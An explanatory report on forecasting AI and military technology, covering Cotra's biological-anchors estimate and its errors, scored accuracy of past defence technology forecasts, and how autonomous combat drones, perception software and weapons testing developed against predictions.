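The horizon is the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. A second is enough if the model is predicting the next word, but if it is planning a military campaign, developers might have to wait months to see how the plan turned out. Each thousandfold increase in the horizon raises Cotra's median estimate about 300-fold, and she named the horizon as her largest source of uncertainty.

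The lifetime anchor shows how much judgement went into the figures. Thirty-two years is about a billion seconds, so a brain running at $10^{15}$ FLOP per second performs $10^{24}$ FLOP by that age. Cotra's median estimate is 10,000 times higher, partly because machines are usually less efficient than their counterparts in nature. She was right to raise the figure, because Google's language model PaLM took $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train in 2022, more than the brain's 32-year total, and was still far from able to replace an adult.

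Cotra then estimated when a developer could afford each amount, using three separate trends:

- **Hardware cost.** The price of computation halves about every 2.5 years, until it has fallen a millionfold.
- **Algorithms.** The computation needed for the same result halves every two to three years, up to a limit that depends on the anchor.
- **Spending.** After 2025 the budget for the largest training run doubles every two years, up to 1 per cent of the largest country's GDP.

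If algorithms double in efficiency every 2.5 years, then before any of the limits apply, effective compute grows each year by a factor of

$$2^{1/2.5} \times 2^{1/2.5} \times 2^{1/2} \approx 2.5$$

The lowest and highest anchors differ by a factor of $10^{13}$, or 43 doublings. Falling hardware prices alone would take 108 years to close this gap. All three trends together would take 33 years, so a forecaster can be this unsure of the requirement and still produce a date within the century.

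Cotra's model gave a 10 per cent chance that such training would be affordable by 2031, a median of 2052, and a 78 per cent chance by 2100. She rounded the median to 2050, then moved it to 2040 in August 2022, chiefly because she now required less of the AI model being trained. She reasoned that a model able to automate most AI research would speed up progress enough for the remaining capabilities to follow soon afterwards, and that it could probably learn that work from fairly short tasks.

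### Which inputs proved wrong

Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), using John Crox's 2025 comparison of Epoch AI's measurements with a later extension of Cotra's model. Cotra was close on hardware prices and spending, but she did not account for training runs getting longer. Her large error was in algorithms, which she expected to improve by about 30 per cent a year, while Epoch AI's figure is 200 per cent. Over five years, those rates produce fourfold and 240-fold gains respectively. Combining these factors, Alexander puts growth in effective compute at 10.7-fold a year, against the 3.6-fold Cotra expected.

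Cotra had written that algorithmic progress was the part of the model she had researched least. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's study of image recognition, which found a halving time of about 16 months. She lengthened this to between two and three years, arguing that researchers can improve a narrow test score faster than a general ability. Her argument was reasonable, but the adjustment was in the wrong direction.

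The size of the error is less certain than Alexander suggests, because the figure of threefold a year is disputed. If the true rate is closer to the 1.57-fold that Patel and Han measured, effective compute has grown about 5.7-fold a year. Cotra's projected growth would still have been too slow, but by much less, and the rapid improvement in models would suggest that her anchors were also too high.

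With Epoch AI's numbers, Crox's version of the model gives a date of about 2030 for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as people). Alexander counts this in the method's favour because many forecasters now expect a similar date. But this is only agreement between forecasts, and several of those forecasters use the same measurements. Alexander concedes that the anchors may have averaged out to a sensible figure by luck.

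In January 2026 Cotra, by then at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, forecast that by the end of the year the best model would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. In February METR estimated that figure at about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, then lowered it to about 12 in March after fixing a bug in its analysis. The 95 per cent interval was 5 to 66 hours, but a model released less than three months earlier had managed only about five. Opus 4.6 solved, at least once, 14 of 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, published that March, Cotra raised her guess for the end of the year to more than 100 hours.

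She also suggested that very long projects may mostly consist of shorter ones, since a team can divide a year of programming into pieces that take a few weeks each. If so, models would seldom need to learn from years-long tasks, and the long-horizon anchor would be too high. Alexander thinks METR's results rule out the short-horizon anchor too, because models can already do tasks that take seconds and are not yet generally intelligent. But METR measures the tasks a model can complete, while Cotra's horizon refers to the tasks it learns from. A model that learned mostly from short tasks and then completed a long one would support the short-horizon anchor.

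### Abstract skill came first

All of these forecasts treat human ability as a single level that machines will reach all at once, though Moravec himself didn't believe this. He described human competence as a landscape that computers were slowly flooding, with arithmetic and memorisation in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. People find the skills on the peaks easy only because their ancestors' survival depended on them.

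One of Moravec's own examples shows how badly brain-equivalents measure difficulty. In 1996 a program called EQP proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to settle for sixty years. It ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer and executed $1.5 \times 10^{14}$ instructions, equivalent by his estimate to a second and a half of computing by a human brain.

At the other end of the scale, he rated a housefly at 100 MIPS. A good desktop processor in 2005 was about a hundred times faster, yet in 2009 the Pentagon's planners still listed collision avoidance among the key technologies for drones. Sensors and air traffic rules explain some of the difficulty, but a fly avoids collisions despite its poor eyesight.

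Machines have gained human skills mostly in the order Moravec predicted. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and by February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 could at least sometimes finish software tasks that take a person more than eight hours. Physical skills have come more slowly and under narrower conditions. Waymo opened its driverless taxis to the public in 2020, fifteen years after a robot car won DARPA's desert race, and only in a part of Phoenix that the company had mapped in detail. Moravec's clearest mistake was to place conversation among the last skills machines would master. Language models became fluent at it well before robots became good with their hands.

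That exception suggests that the supply of examples matters as much as evolution does. The internet held trillions of words of human writing, and a computer can check a million attempted proofs or programs overnight. A robot has to practise in real time or in a simulation that leaves out some of what will go wrong, and no comparable archive records what a hand feels as it picks up a cup. Examples of combat are even scarcer, and the enemy changes tactics once a machine has learned the old ones.

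Some forecasters have stopped using the brain to set the requirement. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts when AI will replace a leading company's programmers, estimates the effective compute required from METR's measurements of coding tasks. To do the same for air combat, a planner would need scores from successive drones on the same missions, against opponents trying to deceive them, and a record of how much computation went into each drone.

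## How accurate are forecasts of military technology twenty to thirty years ahead?

Researchers who have scored old technology forecasts put their accuracy at between 14 and 76 per cent, and much of that gap comes from differences in what they counted as correct. Forecasters were good at naming technologies that would exist in some form twenty or thirty years later. They were much worse at predicting dates, and they missed some of the biggest changes.

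### Would the technology exist?

Kott and Perconti searched for publications from the 1990s that described the military technology of 2020. They dropped any that were vague or gave no clear date, which left five sources:

| Source | Type | Forecasts used |
|---|---|---|
| Peters, 1991 | Novel by a US Army intelligence officer | 12 |
| Newman, 1996 | Article in *US News & World Report* | 20 |
| Vickers, 1996 | Think-tank report | 16 |
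| Scales and a co-author, 1997–98 | Findings of an Army study project | 14 |
| O'Hanlon, 2000 | Book | 33 |

Some of these authors made the same forecast, and merging the duplicates left 81 statements with horizons of 20 to 29 years. Kott and Perconti left out nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and anything purely naval or airborne, because their assessors specialised in ground warfare. They also removed caveats. If an author wrote that a technology might be available by 2020 given enough research progress, they recorded that it would be available by then.

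Ten senior Army scientists then scored the statements in their own fields from 0 ("not true at all") to 1 ("entirely true"). A single working system in any developed country was enough for a score of 1. At least four scientists scored each statement. Where they disagreed, Kott and Perconti used the prevailing view instead of the average, and gave extra weight to whoever knew the field best. Eight scientists scored the statement that a tank, gun or mortar would operate unmanned. Six gave it 1, one gave it 0.7 and one gave it 0.

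The figure of 76 per cent is the average score, 0.76. If a score of at least half counts as correct, 81 per cent of the statements were correct. Seven statements scored exactly half, and counting them as failures lowers the figure to 73 per cent.

The highest figure, 89 per cent, is the share of statements that pointed to a line of research that had advanced and was still funded. This measure is useful to a research manager deciding what to fund, but not to a planner who needs the weapon, because a forecast can count as correct even if the technology never arrives. In a 2025 paper for the NATO Defense College, *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, Kott and Perconti summarised all this as "76% or better" and recommended such forecasts to NATO's research managers.

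### Information technology and everything else

The average hides large differences between fields:

| Category | Average score |
|---|---|
| Sensing and information collection | 0.95 |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | 0.94 |
| Command and control | 0.81 |
| Weapons for targets out of sight | 0.75 |
| Protection | 0.67 |
| Vehicles and aircraft | 0.66 |
| Weapons for targets in direct view | 0.50 |

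The top three categories, which deal with information, average 0.87 over 38 statements. The other four, which deal with physical effects, average 0.65 over 43. Kott and Perconti calculated that a gap this large would arise by chance less than one time in 200. But their test treats the statements as independent, and many of the 38 describe the same network, which gives commanders a live picture of the battlefield. Once that network existed, those forecasts came true together, so a gap this large could arise by chance more often than they calculated.

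An older set of forecasts shows the same pattern. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought "very likely" by 2000. Eight technologists and futurists judged the list for *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002). They found about 80 per cent of the forecasts on computers and communication correct, compared with 50 per cent or less in the eight other fields, which included defence. The forecasts they rated highest included cheap worldwide communication and the pervasive use of computers in business. Among the lowest rated were human hibernation, digging with nuclear explosives, and cheap ground-based missile defence.

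Albright's explanation is that computers were already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, so a forecaster had a trend to extend. This is plausible, since Kahn and Wiener had no such trend for hibernation. But Kott and Perconti, who found the same gap, thought the reasons were "far from obvious".

In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013), Fye and colleagues scored forecasts from many fields for the Pentagon. Forecasts about computers and about autonomous or robotic technologies did better than the rest. This gives some support to the idea that autonomous weapons, which depend on computers, should be among the easier things to forecast. However, Fye and colleagues could not explain the difference, and of the nine attributes they tested, only the forecasting method and the horizon had a statistically significant effect, so the good record for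 robots may be luck.

Kott and Perconti's categories also support the opposite conclusion. They classed unmanned tanks and robot scouts as vehicles. They classed swarms of armed drones, munitions that home on a tank by themselves and automatic target recognition as weapons for targets out of sight, and a gun that finds a target and fires without help as a weapon for targets in direct view. These all belong to the group that averaged 0.65. An autonomous weapon needs good sensing, software and a good vehicle at once. If the three are independent and each succeeds at its category's average rate, the chance that all three arrive on time is about half ($0.95 \times 0.81 \times 0.66 \approx 0.51$).

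### What the 76 per cent leaves out

Only five of the 81 statements, all from O'Hanlon, predict that something would *not* change or arrive, for example that networks would lack the capacity to distribute images on the battlefield. The other 76 predict a new or better technology. So the study mostly measures how often the technologies that defence writers predicted in the 1990s arrived by 2020. Testing whether these writers could tell good ideas from bad ones would require a list of the technologies they considered and rejected.

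Some of the 81 statements forecast for 2020 capabilities that already existed, and would have passed the assessors' test when they were written. Israel had used drones as scouts in 1982, and Soviet tanks could fire laser-guided missiles by the late 1980s. The US Air Force had a stealthy cruise missile in service by the early 1990s, and its JSTARS radar aircraft tracked Iraqi vehicles in 1991.

Other statements on the list contradict each other. Peters expected aircraft to carry lasers that could destroy other aircraft, and a gunship to carry an electromagnetic gun. O'Hanlon expected neither kind of weapon on any aircraft or ground vehicle. At most one side of each dispute can be entirely right, so the list had to contain at least two failures. A planner who read both books in 2000 could not have known which to believe, and averaging their forecasts would not have helped.

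The sources may also be more accurate than typical forecasts of their time, because accurate forecasts are more likely to stay in circulation. Kott and Perconti describe the "uncanny accuracy" of some of the technology in Peters's novel. People keep talking about a novel that got the future right, so a researcher looking for old forecasts twenty-five years later is more likely to find it than a novel that got the future wrong. The search was systematic, so this bias may be small, but nobody can measure it.

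By their own account, the "far more profound limitation" is that they did not count technologies that arrived without anybody forecasting them. An earlier review did count them, and its result was much worse. In 1992 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, published a forecast for the Army called STAR21. For *An Assessment of the Science and Technology Predictions in the Army's STAR21 Report*, Lyons, Chait and Willcox (2008) asked the Army's most senior scientists to grade it. The overall grade was a C. The 104 topics split about evenly between forecasts that were about right, forecasts that were too optimistic, forecasts that were wrong, and topics that STAR21 had missed. Very few forecasts were too pessimistic.

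The chapter on computers, AI and robotics also got a C. It overestimated expert systems and did not foresee that soldiers would use robots to deal with roadside bombs. Elsewhere, STAR21 forecast computer speeds accurately, but no part of the study foresaw the World Wide Web. Its record shows that a correct forecast of computing power can be of little help in predicting what people will do with computers.

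Army scientists graded the forecasts in both studies, so loyalty to the Army does not explain why one set of forecasts got 76 per cent and the other a C. Besides the omissions, part of the reason is probably that STAR21 often specified a method, such as a particular material for chips, while the forecasts from the 1990s mostly specified a function. A forecast that small drones will send pictures to front-line troops can come true whatever material is used for the chips.

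### How much did whole fields change?

O'Hanlon's book supplied 33 of the 81 statements, and he later graded it himself, in a different way. O'Hanlon's *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020* (2018) goes back to an argument of the 1990s, when some American strategists believed that technology was about to transform war. They often cited Moore's law, and claimed that rockets, ground vehicles and other equipment were starting to improve at a comparable pace. O'Hanlon doubted it. He went through 29 kinds of military technology, using basic physics, the engineering literature and conversations with experts, some of them at weapons laboratories, and rated how much each would advance by 2020. In 2018 he rated them again:

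| Rating | What it means | Given in 2000 | Unchanged in 2018 | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Performance improves by a few per cent, or a couple of tens at most | 19 | 17 | Radar and missiles, up to high |
| High | Performance improves by perhaps 50 to 100 per cent | 8 | 0 | Seven down to moderate, robotics up to revolutionary |
| Revolutionary | Forces can do important tasks they could not even attempt before | 2 | 2 | None |

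The two revolutionary fields were computer hardware and software. The seven that disappointed him were chemical sensors, biological sensors, radio communications, laser communications, radio-frequency weapons, non-lethal weapons and biological weapons. He gave himself an A-minus, while acknowledging that others might object to the grade.

That grade is generous, since only 19 of his 29 ratings matched and he was wrong every time in the middle category. Assigning the same 29 ratings at random would have produced 16 or 17 matches on average. He does deserve credit for the top category, where both of his picks were among the three fields that turned out to be revolutionary. Two random picks would both have been right less than one time in a hundred, although computers were a safe choice in 2000.

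O'Hanlon calls his definitions "subjective and somewhat imprecise", and they leave much to the grader's judgment. He still rates infrared detectors and fighter engines as moderate, although the best infrared detectors have up to 100 times as many pixels as they had twenty years earlier, and a modern fighter engine can have twice the thrust of one from the previous generation. He justifies the infrared rating by arguing that no detector can overcome the physical limits, since water and metal still block the radiation. This is a fair point about what sensors can do in war, but his definition uses a different test.

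His success with ships, aircraft and other large platforms is easier to explain. When he wrote, laboratories and shipyards were already working on most of the platforms of 2020, including the F-35 fighter and the *Gerald Ford* aircraft carrier. He admits that "predictions" is almost too grand a word for these forecasts.

The two misses that bother him most are robotics and cybersecurity. He had examined each technology separately, but drones improved because engineers combined several of them. Computers became small enough to guide an aircraft, and other components shrank as well. The wars after September 2001 gave American forces an urgent reason to arm drones, which could hunt for individual people without risking a pilot. A forecaster who got every component right could still have missed the armed drone, because its rise also depended on an unforeseen attack and on how officers responded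 to it.

The armed forces did the opposite of innovating in cybersecurity by putting computers into nearly everything they own while paying little attention to how an enemy might break in. O'Hanlon thinks this may be the most consequential development of the period. It was not one of his 29 technologies, so it did not affect the A-minus grade.

He concluded that progress in a single technology is easier to forecast than how military organisations will use several together. He used the same three ratings for his next forecast, which runs to 2040.

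### Would a naive forecast have done better?

The table compares O'Hanlon's forecasts with two simple baselines, scoring all three against the 2018 ratings. The first baseline is a forecaster who knows nothing about weapons and predicts moderate change in every field. The second is a forecaster who has heard of Moore's law and predicts that computers will transform every technology that uses them, while all others change moderately. The second column of results counts how many steps each forecast was off, so predicting moderate instead of revolutionary change is an error of two steps. The last column squares the steps first, which gives large errors more weight.

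| Forecast made in 2000 | Matches out of 29 | Steps off | Squared steps off |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Hanlon | 19 | 10 | 10 |
| Everything moderate | 24 | 8 | 14 |
| Computers revolutionary, the rest moderate | 26 | 4 | 6 |

The crude rule about computers scores best on every measure. O'Hanlon's twenty-seven judgements about individual technologies, from sonar to biological weapons, were no improvement on it on average, and the seven fields where he had been too hopeful hurt his score the most. But robotics is the field that matters for autonomous weapons, and there his forecast of "high" progress was one step too low, while both naive forecasts were two steps too low. Anyone who had planned on moderate progress in robotics would have been badly surprised. All three scores also depend on O'Hanlon's own ratings of the progress made, which he chose two years before the period ended.

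The result is the opposite for Kott and Perconti's 81 statements. A sceptic in the 1990s who bet that none of the predicted novelties would exist by 2020 would have scored between 18 and 30 per cent, depending on how the five negative statements turned out.

The two results are compatible because one study measures whether a working example exists anywhere, and the other measures how far a whole field of deployable equipment has advanced. Over twenty years, many new weapons pass their tests somewhere, while most of what armies own improves slowly. Planners should therefore expect new kinds of weapons when considering what a hostile laboratory might produce. For what a typical enemy brigade will bring to a battle, forecasts of slow change have been more accurate, except in anything that computers can take over.

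Few collections of forecasts allow even this much comparison, but one from mental health care does. In 1981 researchers described 18 possible developments, of which forecasters expected nine to happen and nine not to. Kott and Perconti report that 13 of the 18 forecasts were right thirty years later. Somebody tossing a coin would do at least that well about one time in twenty. This is modest evidence of skill, but stronger than 76 per cent accuracy on a list where nearly every answer is yes.

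### Whether and when

Under Kott and Perconti's rule, a forecast that a technology would arrive in 2020 counts as a success even if the technology arrived in 2005. For someone who has to time a weapons programme, that fifteen-year error is a failure. The studies that Fye and colleagues worked on counted a forecast as successful only if the event missed the predicted date by no more than 30 per cent of the forecast horizon, early or late. For a forecast made in 2000 about 2020, that means between 2014 and 2026.

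By this test about 38 per cent of forecasts succeeded at horizons of up to ten years, and only 14 per cent at eleven years or more. These figures say little about horizons beyond twenty years, because Fye and colleagues treated such forecasts as outliers and removed them. The scores from the different studies are therefore hard to compare:

| Study | Horizon | What counted as right | Share right |
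|---|---|---|---|
| Kott and Perconti | 20–29 years | A tested system exists anywhere by 2020 | 76% |
| O'Hanlon | 20 years | Same rating in hindsight | 66% |
| Albright | 33 years | Judges call it a good prediction, on average | about 45% |
| Lyons and colleagues | about 15 years | "About right", with omissions counted as errors | about 25% |
| Fye and colleagues | 11–20 years | Happened within 30% of the horizon | 14% |

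Differences in the treatment of dates could explain about half of the gap between 14 and 76 per cent. Fye and colleagues found that forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early. If this holds at long range, about half of the events that did happen came by the forecast date, and all of those forecasts would count as correct under a rule that accepts early arrivals. That could raise 14 per cent to nearly 50. The rest probably comes from the choice of forecasts and from accepting a single prototype anywhere in the world.

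Hardware forecasts would do far better on the stricter test. For forecasts made twenty years ahead, Farmer and Lafond's formula gives a typical error of 3.6 years in the date at which transistors reach a given cost. If the errors follow a bell curve, roughly nine in ten such forecasts would fall within the six years allowed on either side. So when a planner uses a computing forecast to estimate a date for a weapon, most of the error is likely to come from the steps after the hardware forecast.

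Fye and colleagues also found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods, such as extending a measured trend, were best for predicting when. The Pentagon's drone planners had already used a trend for their dates, but it covered only processors and not the skills that the processors were meant to provide.

How accurate a forecast seems can depend heavily on when it is assessed. In 1992, STAR21 looked about 15 years ahead and predicted a future for neural networks. In 2008, Lyons and colleagues reported that neural nets "have not taken hold, at least not in the Army", which was a fair assessment at the end of that period. AlexNet set its image-recognition record four years later, and an assessor in 2018 would probably have praised the same forecast.

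The Pentagon's evidence has its own gaps. The Tauri Group, the consultancy that did the original study, checked 310 forecasts and extended the work in 2012. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), the analysts took 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents, and 2,092 were specific enough to assess. They could find out what had happened for only 1,055 of those, about half, and there is no particular reason to think that the other half were equally accurate. They also tried to predict from a forecast's attributes whether it would be right, and concluded that they couldn't.

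### How sure were the forecasters?

None of these scores takes account of how confident the forecaster was. An event given a 30 per cent chance should usually not happen, but Kott and Perconti removed the caveats and scored such a forecast as if the forecaster had been certain.

Kahn and Wiener are a rare case where the confidence can be estimated. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the claims that their innovations were very likely by 2000. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, takes this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the 100 to come true. About 45 did. The usual way to score this is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gives and what happens, with 1 for an event that occurs and 0 for one that doesn't. Lower is better. At 92 per cent confidence and 45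 per cent correct it comes to

$$0.45 \times (1-0.92)^2 + 0.55 \times 0.92^2 \approx 0.47$$

Giving every item a 50 per cent chance would have scored 0.25. Two of the best-known futurists of their day did much worse than that, if Muehlhauser has read them correctly. He admits that he may have misread them, since they also wrote that they were not trying to predict any particular aspect of the future.

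Most such forecasts are worded too vaguely to check. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* quotes a forecast from 1964 that by 2000 automation would have advanced from "menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines". It is unclear whether a chess computer, or anything else, would satisfy this description. One of the 81 statements for 2020 concerns a "robotic (unmanned?)" ground vehicle (question mark in the original). An unmanned vehicle can be steered by a person over radio, but a robotic vehicle in the stronger sense has to steer itself, and forecasts about autonomous weapons need to distinguish the two.

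Open Philanthropy concluded that past forecasting exercises are little help in judging how far to trust long-range forecasts, and it found the Pentagon work's comparisons with random guessing unconvincing. It had funded a new study, Mullins's *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), which was meant to check at least 400 long-range forecasts, but it found that study hard to learn from too.

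There is better evidence for world politics. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock and colleagues (2023) scored probabilities that experts had given up to 25 years earlier. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would move. Accuracy also fell faster with time on subjects where the specialists had no advantage at short range. If the same is true of weapons, forecasters who cannot beat a naive guess about what drones will do in two years are unlikely to beat one over twenty years, so planners can judge forecasters by their short-range accuracy instead of waiting until the 2040s.

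## Did autonomous combat systems arrive when forecast, and what besides computing held them back?

Most autonomous combat systems arrived late, and not in the form planners had expected. The US Congress wanted a third of the country's deep-strike aircraft to be unmanned by 2010, and none were. By 2026 drones flew about four in five strike missions in Ukraine, but most still needed a person to control them by radio.

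Slow processors caused only part of the delay. The Pentagon cancelled its main combat drone a year after two prototypes planned a practice attack together. Remote control worked well enough in Iraq and Afghanistan that commanders had little need for machines that could act alone. That need grew when Russia and Ukraine began jamming each other's drones.

### Forecasts and outcomes

| Forecast or goal | Made in | Due | Position when due |
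|---|---|---|---|
| A third of US deep-strike aircraft unmanned | 2000 | 2010 | None |
| A third of US ground combat vehicles unmanned | 2000 | 2015 | None |
| US combat drone ready for assessment | 2002 | 2010 | Programme cancelled, successor not yet flown |
| Autonomous robots the norm in combat | 2003 | 2025 | Drones common, but people steered most of them |
| Drones able to fight other aircraft | 2005 | about 2025 | Demonstrated in tests |
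| A machine that can decide whom to kill | 2016 | about 2026 | Depends on the definition |
| Thousands of cheap autonomous systems for US forces | 2023 | 2025 | Hundreds |

Congress set the first two goals in the defence authorisation act for the 2001 budget year. A third of the operational deep-strike fleet, the aircraft that attack targets far behind enemy lines, was to be unmanned by 2010, and a third of ground combat vehicles by 2015. The act called for remotely controlled technology, so a bomber flown by a pilot on the ground would have counted. The armed forces missed both goals, even though neither required a machine that could make decisions. The armed drones in service in 2010, the Predator and the Reaper, were slow propeller aircraft that could survive only where the enemy had no serious air defences.

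Laird's *Evolving U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) Unmanned Systems Research, Development, Test, Acquisition* reports that American forces had thousands of ground robots in Iraq by 2009, but used them to inspect and dispose of bombs. The Pentagon planned to spend about $4 billion on unmanned systems in 2010, with 93 per cent going to aircraft and the remaining $280 million or so to systems on land and at sea. In 2009 it cancelled Future Combat Systems, the Army's largest programme with unmanned combat vehicles.

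The combat drone came closer to its forecast. Boeing's X-45A prototype first flew in 2002 and dropped a guided bomb in 2004. In February 2005, two X-45As on a practice mission encountered a simulated air-defence site that was not in their plan. They calculated which of them had the better position, weapons and fuel for the attack, and that aircraft attacked after a person approved. This was close to the group replanning that the Pentagon's 2001 roadmap had set as a goal for 2007.

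By then the X-45A belonged to J-UCAS, a joint Air Force and Navy programme. The U.S. Department of Defense made a joint combat drone the first goal of its 2005 roadmap, but promised only to "operationally assess" the aircraft "for potential fielding", not to put it into service. The department ended J-UCAS in February 2006. The Air Force turned to a new long-range bomber, which became the B-21 and carries a crew. The Navy kept a smaller project to test whether a drone could operate from an aircraft carrier.

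That project produced the X-47B, which first flew in 2011, took off from and landed on a carrier in 2013, and refuelled in the air in 2015. It never carried weapons. In 2016 the Navy decided that its next carrier drone would be a tanker instead of a strike aircraft, partly because its fighters were spending so many flights refuelling one another.

US Joint Forces Command's *Unmanned Effects: Taking the Human Out of the Loop* (2003) suggested that autonomous, networked robots might be the norm on the battlefield by 2025, according to AFCEA's *Robotics Concepts Take Shape*. In *Military Robots of the Future* (2003), the command wrote that it expected these "tactical autonomous combatants" to work with "some limited human supervision". They would include supply vehicles and scout aircraft as well as armed machines. Drones were normal in Ukraine by 2025, but they usually needed more than limited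 supervision. A typical strike with one small drone still takes three to six people.

### General Selva's decade

In August 2016 General Paul Selva, the second-highest-ranking officer in the US armed forces, said of machines that could decide on their own to kill, "We're a decade or so away from that capability" (Grobe, *Pentagon is worrying about 'Terminator' coming true. Seriously*, 2016). The estimate came from Pentagon technologists, according to C4ISRNET's *No terminators but autonomous systems vital to DoD future* (2016). Selva seemed to suspect that it was too cautious. He recalled people telling him fifteen years earlier that a digital rendering of the world would never happen, and he cited Google Earth to show that they had been wrong.

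In the same talk Selva said that a fully robotic system able to decide whether to harm an adversary already existed, although it was "not terribly good". One example was the Harpy, a small unmanned aircraft that Israel had sold since the 1990s, which circles over an area and dives on any enemy radar it detects. Because radars transmit signals, the Harpy can find them without having to recognize objects by sight. The ten-year forecast must therefore refer to a better system, but Selva did not say how much better, so anyone scoring the forecast now has to choose a standard.

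### What existed by late 2026

The Pentagon's 2005 forecast of drones in air-to-air combat within two decades was about right for demonstrations, but by late 2025 no air force was using them in war. In August 2020, in a contest organised by DARPA, a program by Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five simulated dogfights. In September 2023 software flew a real fighter, the X-62A, in practice combat against a crewed F-16, with safety pilots on board who did not have to take over. In late 2025 a Turkish and an Australian combat drone each destroyed a flying target with an air-to-air missile.

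The US Air Force's next drones, called collaborative combat aircraft, are meant to accompany crewed fighters. Two competing prototypes flew in August and October 2025. The Belfer Center (2025) described the aircraft as semi-autonomous, with a person still in the loop. They are less ambitious than J-UCAS in that a nearby pilot can direct them.

In August 2023 the Pentagon promised that Replicator, its attempt to move faster with cheaper machines, would field several thousand autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. Two years later the program had delivered hundreds. A new organisation, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, then replaced it.

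*Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that automatic target recognition and help with navigation are already routine in Ukraine. In a common arrangement, the pilot picks a target on the video screen and the drone steers itself for the last part of the flight, even if it loses its radio link.

Whether anyone has gone further depends on what counts as full autonomy. Under the CSIS study's demanding definition, a person gives the drone a goal, and the drone plans its route, navigates without satellites, finds and identifies the target, and chooses how to strike it. The study says that nobody has fielded this and that Russia has come closest with the V2U drone, but it later says Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems". These statements conflict unless the second uses a looser definition. Even if a person still plans its route, the V2U could meet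 the Pentagon's definition, which requires only that a weapon select and attack targets without further human intervention.

| System | Stage in late 2026 | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Carrier strike drone (X-47B) | Demonstrated, then abandoned | Set the mission |
| AI-flown fighter | Demonstrated | Ride along and take over if needed |
| Collaborative combat aircraft | Demonstrated | Direct the aircraft and approve attacks |
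| Replicator's drones | Fielded | Approve attacks |
| Drones in Ukraine that guide themselves to a chosen target | Routine combat use | Choose the target |
| Drones that choose their own target (V2U) | Fielded, by the looser definition | Choose the area and launch the drone |

On that reading, the technologists' estimate of about ten years was roughly right for a first fielded version, but too short for routine use or for any machine with the judgement of a trained soldier.

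### Perception software

A weapon that chooses its own targets has to recognise them, and for a long time software could not do this reliably. The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) reported that state-of-the-art software could identify well-specified objects in favourable conditions. An off-road robot still could not tell a bush it could drive over from tall weeds hiding a creek bed.

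The board thought the Pentagon had made this worse by paying for new sensors when it needed better software for the sensors it had. Its example was Microsoft's Kinect, a games accessory that tracks players' movements. The Kinect's designers combined a noisy range sensor with algorithms that had been in the scientific literature for decades, but somebody had to fund the work of refining those algorithms and turning them into a product.

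The board finished gathering evidence in October 2011, a year before AlexNet set its record for recognising photographs. By 2016, the Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* listed both high-volume computing and object recognition among the capabilities already available. It listed steering round obstacles as likely in the near term, and understanding a whole scene or navigating crowded, changing surroundings as possible in the long term.

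More computing power would have shortened this delay, but AlexNet also depended on a large collection of labelled photographs, which faster chips do not supply. Labelled military images are harder to get than photographs of everyday subjects.

Software that has learned from examples works reliably only in conditions like those it was trained on. In the Modern War Institute's *The Autonomy Papers* (2025), Jules Hurst cites an experiment in which a Google program recognised vehicles on the road but made startling mistakes when the same vehicles were turned over. Newer models, trained on far more images, cope better with odd angles. An enemy can still create conditions that no training data includes, for instance by welding a metal shed over a tank, as Russian crews have done.

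The war in Ukraine has eased the shortage of data. By late 2024, a Ukrainian system called OCHI, which pools video from drone crews, had collected about two million hours of footage. A peacetime programme could not have recorded this footage, however much computing power it had.

### Testing

To trust an autonomous weapon, a commander needs evidence that it will seldom attack the wrong thing. If the weapon makes a serious mistake with probability $p$ in each attack, the chance of seeing no mistakes in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. For 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below $p$, testers need enough flawless trials to push this chance down to 5 per cent, which gives

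$$n \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

Showing that a weapon makes fewer than one serious mistake in 1,000 attacks takes about 3,000 trials with no serious mistakes. Showing fewer than one in 10,000 takes about 30,000. If programmers then change the software in a way that could affect the weapon's decisions, the earlier trials no longer prove much. DARPA's team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software on the X-62A over 21 test flights.

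More computing helps with testing because it lets testers simulate more cases. In 2016 the Defense Science Board recommended running thousands of simulated cases and then flying a few real ones to check that the simulation was accurate. Even with faster computers, though, testers still have to decide which surprises to simulate. The board also called the Pentagon's methods inadequate for software that keeps learning after delivery, because such software can behave differently after the test.

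In 2012 the Defense Science Board noted that safety staff at American test ranges expected an unmanned vehicle to follow a scripted path. If it left the path, they often aborted the test, and in many cases the vehicle was damaged or destroyed. An autonomous vehicle is supposed to leave its path when conditions call for it, so staff could end a test just when the vehicle was working as intended.

Testing delays a weapon mainly when nobody needs it immediately. The same board found that the autonomous technology in service had bypassed formal testing altogether because the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan were too urgent. It also matters how much each trial costs. Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, so even at the low end of that range it launches 3,000 in less than half a day. Nobody could test a robotic fighter that often. However, combat is a poor way to test drones, because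 one that hits the wrong vehicle is destroyed and its crew may never learn of the mistake.

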